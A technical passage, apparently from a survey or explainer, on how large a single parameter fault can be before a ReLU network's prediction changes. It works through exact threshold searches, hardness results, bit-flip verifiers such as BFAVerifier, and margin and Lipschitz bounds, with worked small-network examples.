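Equation 6 omits ReLU's clipping, although the networks it describes use ReLU. This makes no difference for neuron 1's bias, because A loses its lead before the neuron turns off. Neuron 2 turns off after its bias drops by 1, when A still leads C by 2, and further drops have no effect. The formula wrongly predicts that C would tie with A at a drop of 2. Neuron 3's bias must rise by 1 to turn the neuron on and by another 1 to close the gap, so the true threshold is 2. The formula omits the first part and gives 1.

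Both mistakes are on the safe side, and this holds in general. ReLU never amplifies or reverses a change in its input, so s is never larger in size than δ and never has the opposite sign. A fault that satisfies equation 6 for every rival is therefore harmless. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a designer who relies on it may protect parameters that need no protection.

Equation 7, for an input weight, has a more serious error. With w for the stored weight that the fault corrupts, it reads

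δ < ± gap(r) ÷ (w × v(r) − w × v(p))

Both products in the denominator should contain the input value x instead of the weight w, because an error of δ in the weight shifts the pre-activation by δ × x, whatever the weight's correct value was. The next table compares the printed and corrected formulas for all six input weights. All figures are absolute values, measured against B, the rival that sets every threshold here.

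| Weight | Stored value w | Input value x | Equation 7 as printed | With x in place of w | With ReLU as well (true threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Input 2 to neuron 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Input 1 to neuron 2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Input 2 to neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 1 to neuron 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2 to neuron 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

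For the weight from input 2 to neuron 1, the printed formula gives a threshold of 2.67, four times the true value of 2/3. A decrease of 1 is within the printed threshold but turns neuron 1 off, and the network then predicts B, with a logit of 2 against A's 1. The printed formula also gives too high a threshold for the weight from input 2 to neuron 2.

It gives the right size for the other four weights, but only by coincidence. For the weights from input 1 to neurons 1 and 2, w and x have the same size. For the two weights into neuron 3, using w instead of x doubles the result, which makes up for the missing wake-up distance. Checking only one or two weights could therefore easily miss the error.

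The effect of this error depends on the network. Leaving clipping aside, the printed formula overstates the threshold whenever the weight is smaller in size than the input value. In the hardware of Alam and colleagues, inputs are 0 or 1 and weights are integers, so a nonzero weight is always at least as large in size as the input, and the printed limit is correct or too strict. If the weight is zero, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit, although an error in that weight can still change the prediction whenever its input bit is 1. Alam and colleagues measured their fault counts by trying the faults, so the counts do not depend on the formula. Their design method might depend on it, because they used the conditions as constraints during training.

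A conference poster by the same team refers readers to the 2019 paper for details and prints both conditions in the same form, with the weight still in the denominator of the second. In a later journal article, *Neural network-based inherently fault-tolerant hardware cryptographic primitives without explicit redundancy checks*, the team (Alam, Bag and colleagues, 2021) again constrains the parameters during training, and tests a component of a second cipher, PRESENT, alongside the one from AES. Before using the input-weight condition from any of these publications, readers should check that its denominator contains the input value. For an active neuron, doubling the input value while keeping the gaps and outgoing weights the same should halve the limit.

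## Deeper networks: finding the exact threshold, and when that becomes hard

In a network with several hidden layers, the conditions derived so far still apply to the output layer and the last hidden layer, because a fault there leaves everything earlier unchanged. A fault in an earlier layer passes through at least one more layer of ReLUs. No single formula gives its threshold, but a short procedure can find it exactly for a given input.

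### Why the logits are piecewise linear

Suppose a fault adds δ to one weight in an early layer of a ReLU network, and the input stays the same. The weight multiplies an activation h from the previous layer. Since h does not depend on δ, the pre-activation changes by δ × h, a linear function of δ. ReLU then replaces any negative pre-activation with zero, which puts a bend in the line. Later layers take weighted sums of these bent lines, and their ReLUs may add more bends. Each logit is therefore a piecewise linear function of δ, and a new piece can begin only where some neuron switches on or off.

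This argument requires the network to use the parameter in only one layer. The parameter can appear any number of times within that layer, because every pre-activation there still changes in proportion to δ.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compute every point at which a network's output changes from one linear formula to another as its input moves along a straight line. Their method can be applied to parameter faults because, as δ grows, the pre-activations of the faulty layer move along a straight line, and the later layers process that line just as a whole network would process a line of inputs. The method also covers convolution, batch normalisation and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

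### The search, step by step

The following procedure finds the threshold for increases in one parameter. For decreases, the same steps run in the other direction.

1. Run the network at δ = 0 and record every pre-activation and every logit gap.
2. Compute the slopes, meaning the change in each value per unit of δ. In the faulty layer, the slope is the activation that the weight multiplies, or 1 for a bias. A neuron that is on passes its slope to the next layer, multiplied by its outgoing weights. A neuron that is off passes on zero.
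3. Find the next switch. For each neuron whose pre-activation is moving towards zero, divide its distance from zero by the size of its slope. The smallest result is the distance δ can rise before a neuron switches.
4. For each shrinking gap, divide the gap by the rate at which it shrinks. If the smallest result is no larger than the distance to the next switch, the search ends, and the threshold is the current δ plus that result.
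5. Otherwise, move δ to the switch, update all the values and return to step 2. If no gap is shrinking and no neuron is moving towards zero, the threshold is infinite.

A neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero counts as on if the pre-activation is about to rise and as off otherwise. To map the whole tolerant set, the search has to continue after a gap closes, because the gap could open again.

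### A tolerant set with a hole

The running example has only one hidden layer, so a fault passing through two layers needs another small network. This one has two classes, P and R. Its first hidden layer has a single neuron, whose pre-activation is 0 for the input in question. The second hidden layer has two neurons, a and b, which both receive the first neuron's activation with a weight of 1. Their biases are 0 and −2. R's logit is the activation of a, and P's logit is 1 plus twice the activation of b. If the first neuron's bias is wrong by δ, P's lead over R is

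gap = 1 − ReLU(δ) + 2 × ReLU(δ − 2)

| Range of δ | Neuron b | Slope of the gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Off | 0 | Stays at 1 |
| 0 to 2 | Off | −1 | Falls from 1 to −1 |
| Above 2 | On | +1 | Rises from −1 without limit |

As δ increases from 0, the next switch is at δ = 2, but the gap closes at δ = 1, so the threshold for increases is 1. Above δ = 2, neuron b adds 2 to P's logit for every 1 that neuron a adds to R's, and P's logit is again the larger once δ passes 3. The tolerant set therefore consists of every δ below 1 and every δ above 3.

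Testing only the largest possible fault would miss this hole. If the number format limited δ to 10, a test at 10 would find a gap of 7, even though an error of 2 makes the network predict R. The halving search of Chen and colleagues could make the same mistake. This rarely mattered in their tests, where 99.63% of the bits that the search marked as critical were critical.

Narrow bands like this occur in trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. As they varied the distance to an approaching aircraft, the exact method found a short stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left". Testing at regularly spaced distances missed the short stretch. They varied an input rather than a parameter, but the piecewise linear behaviour is the same.

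### The same effect from one convolution weight

Because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, a single hidden layer is enough to produce a hole. Suppose the filter, which is the group of reused weights, is 1 and −1 with no bias, and the image is a row of three pixels with values 1, 1 and 3. The pre-activation is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 at the first position and 1 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −2 at the second.

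If a fault raises the filter's first weight by δ, the pre-activations become δ and δ − 2, because the weight multiplies a pixel of value 1 at both positions. Let R's logit be the activation at the first position, and P's logit be 1 plus twice the activation at the second. The gap is again 1 − ReLU(δ) + 2 × ReLU(δ − 2), with the same hole from 1 to 3. An error in the filter's bias would have the same effect here, because the layer adds the bias at every position.

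For convolutions, only step 2 of the search changes. Each position that uses the faulty weight gets its own starting slope, equal to the value the weight multiplies there.

### How many pieces there can be

The amount of computation the search needs depends on the number of straight pieces. Along one piece, each pre-activation in the next layer changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero only once. A layer of d neurons can therefore cut the piece in at most d places, leaving at most d + 1 pieces. After l layers, there are at most (d + 1)^l pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur write as O(d^l). This limit grows exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with layer width when the depth is fixed.

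Sotoudeh and Thakur prove only the upper limit, but a well-known construction shows that exponential growth can happen. Take a layer with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), and combine them as 2 times the first minus 4 times the second. As x goes from 0 to 1, this combination rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Feeding the result into another such layer splits every piece in two. If x is the activation of an earlier neuron whose bias is wrong by δ, twenty of these layers divide the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1 into 1,048,576 pieces. A gap equal to 0.5 minus the final output would have more than half a million holes.

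Trained networks seem to stay far below such extremes. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most neurons did not switch along the lines they studied. Their method often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but it took over an hour on very large image classifiers, mainly because of their max-pooling layers. For three convolutional image classifiers, the lines from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses the same count, the smallest number of intervals on which the network is linear, to measure how complex a network is along a line.

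A parameter fault affects only the layers from the fault onwards, which tends to reduce the number of pieces. But finding all the thresholds takes two searches per parameter, one for each direction, so a network with 100,000 parameters needs 200,000 searches for a single input.

### Where piecewise linearity fails

If two layers use the same stored weight, δ affects both the second layer's weight and the activation it multiplies. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two successive neurons that share a stored weight of 1, and the result is R's logit. With a fault of δ, this logit is (1 + δ)². If P's logit is 4, the gap is 3 without a fault and initially shrinks by 2 per unit of δ, so the search would put the threshold at 1.5. The true threshold is 1, because (1 + 1)² = 4. The search overestimates how large a fault is safe because it treats a steepening curve as a straight line. Recurrent networks,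 which apply the same weights at every time step, have this problem with every recurrent weight.

Attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words, multiplies activations by one another and applies softmax, so a fault in an earlier layer can put δ into products and exponentials. Normalisation has a similar effect if the network computes the average and spread from the current input, because it then divides by a quantity that depends on δ. Batch normalisation in a trained classifier usually uses fixed averages from training instead, so the logits remain piecewise linear.

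### From one input to a region of inputs

A threshold for one image may not hold for a slightly brighter copy of it. To guarantee the prediction for every input in a region, an engineer needs the smallest threshold in that region.

In the running example, the weight from input 2 to neuron 1 could fall by up to 2/3 for the input (1, 2). If input 2 can take any value x from 1.5 to 2.5, the limit becomes 1/x + 1/6. This is smallest at x = 2.5, so the region's threshold is about 0.57. The margin at that point is 2.125, larger than the margin of 2 at (1, 2), but the faulty weight multiplies a larger input.

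This formula has x in a denominator because the fault's effect is the product δ × x, and both δ and x are now unknown. In a larger network, the ReLUs can also be on or off in many combinations. Checking a region is hard for ReLU networks even without faults. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists the standard version of this problem as co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Allowing one parameter to vary as well cannot make the problem easier.

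### Many uncertain parameters

Wurm's main result on faults concerns networks in which many parameters are uncertain at once, each within its own small range. The problem is to decide whether some combination of parameter values and some permitted input produce an unsafe output. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Completeness means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it, so a fast method for checking these faults would also give a fast way to decide whether any such system has a solution.

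The result holds even for networks of identity nodes, which output their weighted sums unchanged. If every parameter is known, such a network is linear, and the usual verification questions about it have fast algorithms. When parameters are uncertain, each layer multiplies unknown weights by activations that depend on other unknown weights, so a chain of ten layers can contain a product of ten unknowns.

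The proof turns a system of equations into a network. It sets the input to 1, so a node with one incoming connection takes the value of that connection's weight. A constraint such as a + b = c then needs only a condition on three outputs. For a constraint such as a × b = 1, Wurm uses one stored parameter, q, on two connections. One connection multiplies a by q, and the other copies q to an output. The unsafe outputs are those where the copy equals b and the product equals 1, so a × b = 1.

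The shared parameter makes it possible to compare q with b. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when each connection has its own parameter with an independent range. Sharing is realistic, however, because a convolution uses each filter weight on many connections. The proof uses a single input, so the problem's difficulty comes entirely from the uncertain parameters, not from a region of inputs.

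The problem stays hard under tighter tolerances. It remains complete even if each of a network's P parameters can be off by at most 1/P^k, for any fixed power k. With k = 2, each parameter in a 1,000-parameter network can be off by at most one millionth.

In the identity-node proof, an unsafe output has to satisfy several equations exactly, which is a much stricter condition than a changed prediction. Wurm's companion result for ReLU networks is closer to classification because it concerns a single output, which could be a logit gap. It shows that deciding whether this output stays above zero for every permitted combination is complete for the complementary class, which consists of problems about whether a statement holds for all real values.

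Neither result settles the single-parameter case. Wurm notes that the hardness proof does not apply when exactly one parameter is uncertain, and that the complexity of this case is unknown. For one fixed input, the step-by-step search finds the exact threshold, but it may have to go through exponentially many pieces.

### Verifiers for bit flips

Quantised networks store their parameters as small integers, often 8 bits long, so flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight can produce only eight wrong values. For a single input, an engineer can test every possible flip, which takes about a million runs for a network with 130,000 parameters. A region of inputs usually contains far too many to test this way.

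*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whole regions of inputs for one faulty parameter at a time, with up to four flipped bits. The tool finds a range that contains every value the flips could produce, then computes bounds on the outputs for all values in that range and all inputs in the region. If the bounds cannot rule out a changed prediction, the tool splits the range in half and repeats the check.

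Unlike the halving search of Chen and colleagues, this splitting does not assume that larger errors do more harm. The tool has to prove each part of the range safe, so it cannot miss a hole. Its bounds can be too loose to prove a harmless parameter safe, so it passes unresolved parameters to an exact solver. The solver represents each possible wrong value with a yes-or-no variable, which works because the list of values is finite. Zhang and colleagues show that this exact stage is NP-complete even for one faulty parameter, so its running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

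They tested the tool on classifiers of handwritten digits with 4-bit and 8-bit parameters, allowing one hour per check.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 layers of 10 to 50 neurons | 8,280 to 52,460 | All parameters | Solved all 2,160 checks |
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | 109,700 | All parameters | 34 of 360 checks ran out of time |
| 5 layers of 100 neurons | 129,900 | All parameters | 54 of 360 checks ran out of time |
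| 5 layers of 1,024 neurons | 6.06 million | A random sample, using bounds only | No verdict on the whole network |

Some of these checks used a single image and a single bit flip, the fault model used here. Zhang and colleagues ran 120 such checks on six of the small 8-bit networks. In 69 of them, the tool found a flip that changed the prediction. On average, it had still proved at least 99.2% of the parameters in each network safe, so a network can fail this check even when nearly all its parameters are safe.

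Zhang and colleagues report that larger networks appeared more tolerant than small ones, but the pattern was not consistent. The network with five layers of 30 neurons passed all 20 of its single-image checks, while the one with five layers of 50 failed all 20.

They also ran 165 checks on ACAS Xu networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The tool found a harmful flip in 133, proved 14 safe and ran out of time on 18. Vulnerable parameters were more common in the earlier layers of these networks and in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers. Protecting only the output layer would therefore miss many of them.

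The method can handle convolutions in principle, but Zhang and colleagues expect looser bounds because the same uncertain weight appears at many positions. Checking faults in two parameters at once is much harder because a network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues leave grouping these pairs efficiently to future work. For large networks or many simultaneous faults, the practical alternative is a guarantee based on margins and Lipschitz constants, which is looser but needs less computation.

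## Guaranteed bounds from margins and Lipschitz constants

The simplest guarantee requires only the margin m and a limit on how far the logits can move. If every logit moves by less than m/2, the predicted class cannot change.

To prove this, let p be the predicted class and r any other class. After the change, p's logit is still above y(p) − m/2. The new logit of r is below y(r) + m/2, which is at most y(p) − m/2 because y(r) was at most y(p) − m. Therefore p still has the largest logit.

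The limit of m/2 is the best possible without further information. In the running example, where A's logit is 5 and B's is 3, lowering A's by 1 and raising B's by 1 produces a tie at 4.

This half-margin lemma holds no matter what changed the logits, whether a fault, rounding or compression. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language and image models. If no answer's score changes by more than half a chosen buffer, the margin changes by at most the buffer.

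The lemma can be far too conservative for a single fault. A fault in an output bias moves only one logit, so the true limit is the whole margin. A hidden-layer fault can move several logits together without changing their order. For example, the earlier increase of 3 in neuron 2's bias moved the logits of A and B by far more than the lemma's limit of 1, but A remained the predicted class.

### From logits to parameters

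A Lipschitz constant turns the limit on the logit change into a limit on the parameter change. If the constant is L, a parameter change of size s, measured by a p-norm, moves the logits by at most L × s. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the individual changes, the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute value.

Theorem 4.1 of Evans and Tanner combines the constant with the margin. With Δθ for the change to all the parameters, the predicted class can change only if

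margin ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) × L × ‖Δθ‖ₚ

To derive it, suppose that a rival overtakes the predicted class. The fall in the predicted class's logit plus the rise in the rival's must be at least the margin. The p-norm of these two changes is smallest when each is half the margin, so the logits must move by at least the margin divided by 2^((p−1)/p) in p-norm. They can move by at most L × ‖Δθ‖ₚ, which gives the inequality. For the infinity-norm, the factor is 2 and the theorem becomes the half-margin lemma.

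Evans and Tanner measure the margin from the true class, so their guarantee covers only correctly classified inputs. The same proof works for every input if the margin is measured from the predicted class instead.

The theorem adapts a 2019 result by Li, Haque and colleagues about changes to a network's input. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) restates that result with the same factor, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points to a related 2018 guarantee for inputs. A Lipschitz constant computed for inputs cannot replace one for parameters. In the output layer, for example, the effect of changing an activation depends on the weights, while the effect of changing a weight depends on the activations.

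### The bound on the example's output weights

For the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are 2, 1 and 0. If only the output weights can change, each norm has an exact Lipschitz constant.

| Norm | Factor | Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed safe below | Change that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | 2 (largest activation) | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | Raise B's weight from neuron 1 by 1 |
| 2-norm | √2 | √5 (length of the activation vector) | 2 ÷ (√2 × √5) ≈ 0.63 | Move four weights by 0.4 or 0.2 |
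| Infinity-norm | 2 | 3 (sum of the activations) | 2 ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 0.33 | Move the same four weights by 1/3 each |

The 2-norm guarantee of 0.63 is well below 1, the smallest exact threshold of any single output weight, but it is tight if the whole matrix may change. Lowering A's weights from neurons 1 and 2 by 0.4 and 0.2, and raising B's by the same amounts, makes A and B tie at 4. This change has a 2-norm of √0.4, or about 0.63. The bound is loose for a single fault only because such a fault changes one weight rather than four.

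A single-parameter fault has the same size in every p-norm, because all other parameter changes are zero. For single faults, we can therefore use whichever norm gives the largest bound. For output weights under ReLU, that is the 1-norm, and the bound equals the margin divided by the largest activation, which is exactly the smallest single-weight threshold.

The choice matters more in wide layers. If n hidden neurons are equally active, the 2-norm guarantee is smaller than the exact single-weight threshold by a factor of √(2n), which is 32 for 512 neurons.

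### One gap and one parameter

A sharper guarantee for single faults uses the sensitivity of one logit gap to one parameter. Let K(r) be an upper limit on how much the gap to rival r can change per unit of change in the parameter. A fault of size |δ| can shrink the gap by at most K(r) × |δ|, so the predicted class stays the same if

|δ| < gap(r) ÷ K(r), for every rival r

This version uses a separate logit gap for each rival class and excludes parameters that did not change. Shifts common to both logits also cancel, because K is defined for the difference between them.

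For a weight into the example's hidden layer, K(r) is the size of the input value times the difference between the neuron's outgoing weights to p and r. The weight from input 2 to neuron 1 has K = 2 × 1.5 = 3 for rival B, which gives a bound of 2/3, equal to the exact threshold. The weight from input 2 to neuron 3 has K = 2 × 2 = 4, which gives a bound of 0.5. Its exact threshold is 1, because the neuron stays inactive for the first half of that change. Across all 21 parameters, the guarantee covers any single-parameter fault smaller than 0.5, while the exact limit for the network is 2/3.

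In a deeper ReLU network, K can be computed from the paths between the fault and the gap. Each path contributes the product of the absolute values of the weights along it, with the difference between the outgoing weights to p and r used at the last step. K is the sum of these products, multiplied by the activation or input that feeds the faulty weight. One backward pass per rival gives K for every parameter, provided that the network uses each parameter only once.

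The guarantee is conservative for the two-layer network whose tolerant set had a hole. The path through neuron a contributes 1 and the path through neuron b contributes 2, so K = 3. With a gap of 1, the guarantee is 1/3, while the exact search found a threshold of 1. The guarantee is smaller because K counts both paths as if they narrowed the gap, although the path through b widens it. However, the guaranteed range cannot contain a hole.

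*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves an inequality of this kind for many simultaneous parameter changes. In a specially built network, the output changes by at most a sum of the parameter changes, with coefficients of 2 for hidden weights and biases, 1 for the output bias, and 0 for the output weight of a neuron that is always off. For a single fault, only one term remains. The inequality holds for all inputs between 0 and 1, provided every parameter stays between −2 and 2. Some limit on the parameters is necessary when several layers can change, because an error in a hidden weight then passes through output weights that may also be wrong.

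### Why a gradient is not a guarantee

The gradient, which machine-learning software computes automatically, gives the slope of each logit at the network's current parameters. When a fault changes one parameter that the network uses in a single layer, this slope gives the exact change in each logit until a neuron switches on or off. The gradient gives no guarantee beyond that point, so it can't replace K in a bound that must also cover larger faults.

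Neuron 3 is off in the example, so the gradient of every logit with respect to its bias is zero. A gradient estimate would therefore put no limit on the size of the fault, but raising the bias by 2 makes A and B tie.

When several parameters change, the estimate can fail even if no neuron switches. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two successive ReLU neurons with weights u and v, both equal to 1. The output, u × v, is the logit of class R, and the logit of class P is fixed at 4. The margin is 3 and the gradient's length is √2, so using the gradient in the 2-norm formula would give a safe limit of 3 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 1.5. But raising both weights to 2 ties the logits at 4, and the 2-norm of that change is only √2, about 1.41.

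The product u × v becomes steeper as the weights grow, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all values of u and v. A constant for several layers is valid only within a stated range of parameter values. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves one for networks whose parameters all have size at most B, with B at least 1. For ReLU and inputs between −1 and 1, no logit moves by more than

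(2 × B × d)^L × n × the largest parameter change

where d is the width of the widest layer, including the input and output, L is here the number of hidden layers, and n is the number of parameters.

Halving the example's input to (0.5, 1) and doubling the hidden layer's incoming weights brings the input into range without changing any logit. With B about 2, d = 3, L = 1 and n = 21, the multiplier is about 12 × 21 = 252. By the half-margin lemma, the prediction then stays the same if no parameter is wrong by more than about 0.004. The proof adds up the effects of changing one parameter at a time, so the bound for a single fault can omit the factor of 21, which raises the limit to about 0.08. The smallest exact threshold in this rescaled network is 1.

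Depth makes such bounds much looser. With ten hidden layers of the same width, the factor of 12 would become 12^10, or about 62 billion. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise the same objection to bounds that multiply the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and it is rarely below 1.

The growth depends on the size of the weights as well as on depth. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) restates an older bound that contains the factor L² × R^(L−1), where L is the number of weight layers and R ≥ 1 is an upper limit on the sum of the absolute weights into any neuron. This factor grows only as the square of the depth if R is 1, but roughly doubles with every added layer if R is 2.

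### The smallest change that produces chosen logits

Evans and Tanner also derive an exact formula, their Theorem 3.1, for changes confined to one layer's weight matrix. It starts from a complete list of target logits and finds the smallest change to the matrix, in the 2-norm, that makes the network produce them. For a single input, the calculation has two steps:

1. Work backwards from the target logits to the pre-activations that the layer would need to produce. Call the required change in them Δz.
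2. Find the smallest weight change that produces Δz. Its 2-norm is the length of Δz divided by the length of the vector of activations entering the layer.

The second step works because only the component of a weight change parallel to the incoming activations affects the output, and any other component just increases the norm of the change.

The first step requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning that some pre-activations near the current ones must produce the chosen logits. ReLU can break this condition because an inactive neuron discards information. In the running example, only neurons 1 and 2 are active, and two neurons cannot move three logits independently. A small change in the hidden layer therefore cannot produce most sets of target logits. Even if every pre-activation stays positive, so that ReLU has no effect, the weights that follow must still be invertible.

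A target list also specifies more than a class change requires. Evans and Tanner tested targets that lowered the true class's logit and raised the runner-up's by just over half the margin each, with the other logits fixed. In the output layer, these targets give the smallest parameter change that changes the class, and the formula agrees with the 2-norm bound. In a hidden layer, other targets may change the class with a smaller parameter change.

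A two-class network shows the difference. Its input is 1, and its two hidden neurons have incoming weights of 2 and 1 and no biases, so their activations are 2 and 1. P's outgoing weights are 2 and 1 and its bias is 0, so its logit is 5. R's outgoing weights are 0 and 1 and its bias is 2, so its logit is 3. To bring both logits to 4, the first activation must fall by 1 and the second must rise by 1. This weight change has a 2-norm of √2, or about 1.41, which is the formula's answer. But lowering only the first incoming weight by 1 makes both logits 3, so a single-parameter fault of size 1 reaches the class boundary.

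Theorem 3.1 gives one hidden-layer perturbation that changes the class, so the size of that perturbation is an upper limit on the smallest one that does. Theorem 4.1 gives a lower limit, which is the only one of the two that can serve as a safety guarantee.

### The five-layer and ten-layer tests

Evans and Tanner tested Theorem 3.1 on a five-layer network with leaky ReLU, trained to sort points in a plane into four classes. For one input, they retrained one layer at a time to produce the wrong class while penalising the size of the change. They repeated this with three penalty strengths.

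| Layer | Size from Theorem 3.1 | Largest change that left the class the same | Smallest change that altered the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.112 |

No class change occurred below the predicted size. In layers 4 and 5, retraining changed the class at sizes of 0.110 and 0.112, only about 6% and 7% above the predictions of 0.104 and 0.105. The evidence for the first layer is much weaker, because no run produced a weight change between 0.043 and 0.566 in size. A run that left the class unchanged also doesn't prove that every change of that size is harmless, since retraining may have moved the weights in a direction that was inefficient at changing the class.

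A second test used a ten-layer linear network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Retraining never changed the class with a perturbation smaller than the Theorem 4.1 bound, and the bound rose and fell from layer to layer with the perturbation sizes that retraining found. Allowing more layers to change together reduced the total change needed. The minimum cannot increase when more layers may change, because any solution that uses fewer layers remains available.

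Evans and Tanner compute the Lipschitz constant of one layer by multiplying the later weight matrices together, taking the spectral norm of the product, and multiplying that norm by the length of the incoming activation vector. They state this formula for any activation function that never amplifies a change. It is correct for a linear network but can fail with ReLU. Suppose a value z feeds two neurons with weights 1 and −1, and the next layer adds their outputs. The product of the weights is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so z has no effect according to the formula, but with ReLU the output is the absolute value of z. Multiplying the separate norms of the layers avoids this error but gives a looser bound.

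### The pruning test on ResNet18

In the third experiment, Evans and Tanner trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after pruning. Pruning replaces the weights closest to zero with zero, usually to save memory. They tracked one input, which had a margin of 2.55, as they pruned more of the network.

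| Weights pruned | 2-norm of the change | Largest loss of margin the bound allows | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 0.0168 (as printed) | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The estimated Lipschitz constant was about 564, so the theorem guarantees that the class stays the same up to a norm of 2.55 ÷ (√2 × 564), or about 0.0032. The class changed at a norm between 0.0726 and 0.0914, which is 23 to 29 times larger.

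The figures in the 11% row are inconsistent. The printed norm of 0.0168 would allow a loss of about 13.4, not 5.40. It is also larger than the norm at 12%, although pruning more weights should increase the change. A norm of about 0.0068 would fit both the 5.40 and the neighbouring rows, so the printed value may contain a wrong digit. Both values exceed the safe limit of 0.0032, so the inconsistency does not affect the comparison.

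Much of the difference between the guaranteed and actual limits arises because the Lipschitz constant describes the most damaging direction in which all the weights could move, and pruning moves them in a different one. At 16% pruning, the margin fell by only 1.32, although the bound allowed a fall of 57.77. An attacker who could choose every weight change might need a change whose norm is much closer to 0.0032.

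Evans and Tanner call the result a provable threshold for this network and input, given their assumptions. However, they estimated the constant from gradients at individual parameter settings, and the example with u and v showed that such gradients do not limit how steep the slope can be further away. They used power iteration, which starts from a random direction and repeatedly turns it towards the steepest one. Apart from small numerical errors, stopping early can only underestimate the steepest slope and so overstate the safe range. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.2%, which suggests that the calculation had settled, but it still measured only local slopes, which do not establish a global limit.

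The ratio of 23 to 29 is also a poor guide to single faults, because pruning changes a large share of the weights at once. When only one weight changes, only its own slope matters, and that slope is never steeper than the overall maximum and is usually much smaller in a network of this size. For most weights, the bound would therefore probably be even further from the exact threshold.

The same paper applies both theorems to Phi-2, a language model, to find how far low-rank compression can go before outputs change. The matrices have a full rank of 2,560. The limit was a rank of about 1,900 under a gradient version of Theorem 3.1 and about 2,100 under Theorem 4.1. Theorem 4.1 therefore allows less compression, as expected of a lower limit. Evans and Tanner describe the gradient version as a tool for studying sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

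If the change to the output layer is already known, its effect on the margin can be computed directly, without a bound. Evans and Tanner did this for a ResNet18 with a backdoor that low-rank compression activates, measuring how much the margin between the top two classes shrank when they cut the last layer's rank from 10 to 9. A clean image's margin fell by 4.34 from 19.24, so its class stayed the same. For an image with the backdoor's trigger, the reduction was 16.74, which exceeded the original margin of 8.21 and changed the class.

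### When every weight may move

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, ask what happens if every weight in a layer may move by up to ε, each in the most harmful direction. For the output layer, they prove that no logit gap can shrink by more than

2 × ε × the sum of the activations

The factor of 2 appears because the predicted class's logit can fall by as much as the rival's rises. In the running example, the bound is 6ε, so the predicted class cannot change for ε below 1/3, the same limit as in the infinity-norm row.

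For an earlier layer, their bound is a product of ε and these quantities:

- the sum of the absolute values entering the layer
- for each later hidden layer, the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron
- the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights

In the example's hidden layer, the input values sum to 3 and the output weights of A and B differ by 1.5, 0.5 and 2, which sum to 4. The gap of 2 can therefore shrink by at most 12ε, so the prediction is safe for ε below 1/6. The exact limit is 1/3, where neuron 1's activation has fallen to 1, neuron 2's has risen to 2, neuron 3 is about to switch on, and A and B tie at 4. The bound is half the exact limit because it counts neuron 3 as active from the start.

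When several layers have errors, Tsai and colleagues add the layers' contributions and evaluate later layers at the largest activations that the earlier errors could produce. If all the weights in both layers of the example may change, the bound guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for ε up to about 0.10. The definition printed before the theorem for all layers uses the largest sum of weights out of a neuron, but the correct one for the argument is the sum into a neuron, which their single-layer theorem uses.

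This guarantee also applies to single faults, where the other weights are unchanged, but it is too conservative to be a good estimate for them. With 512 equally active neurons, the output-layer limit is 1,024 times smaller than the exact threshold for one weight.

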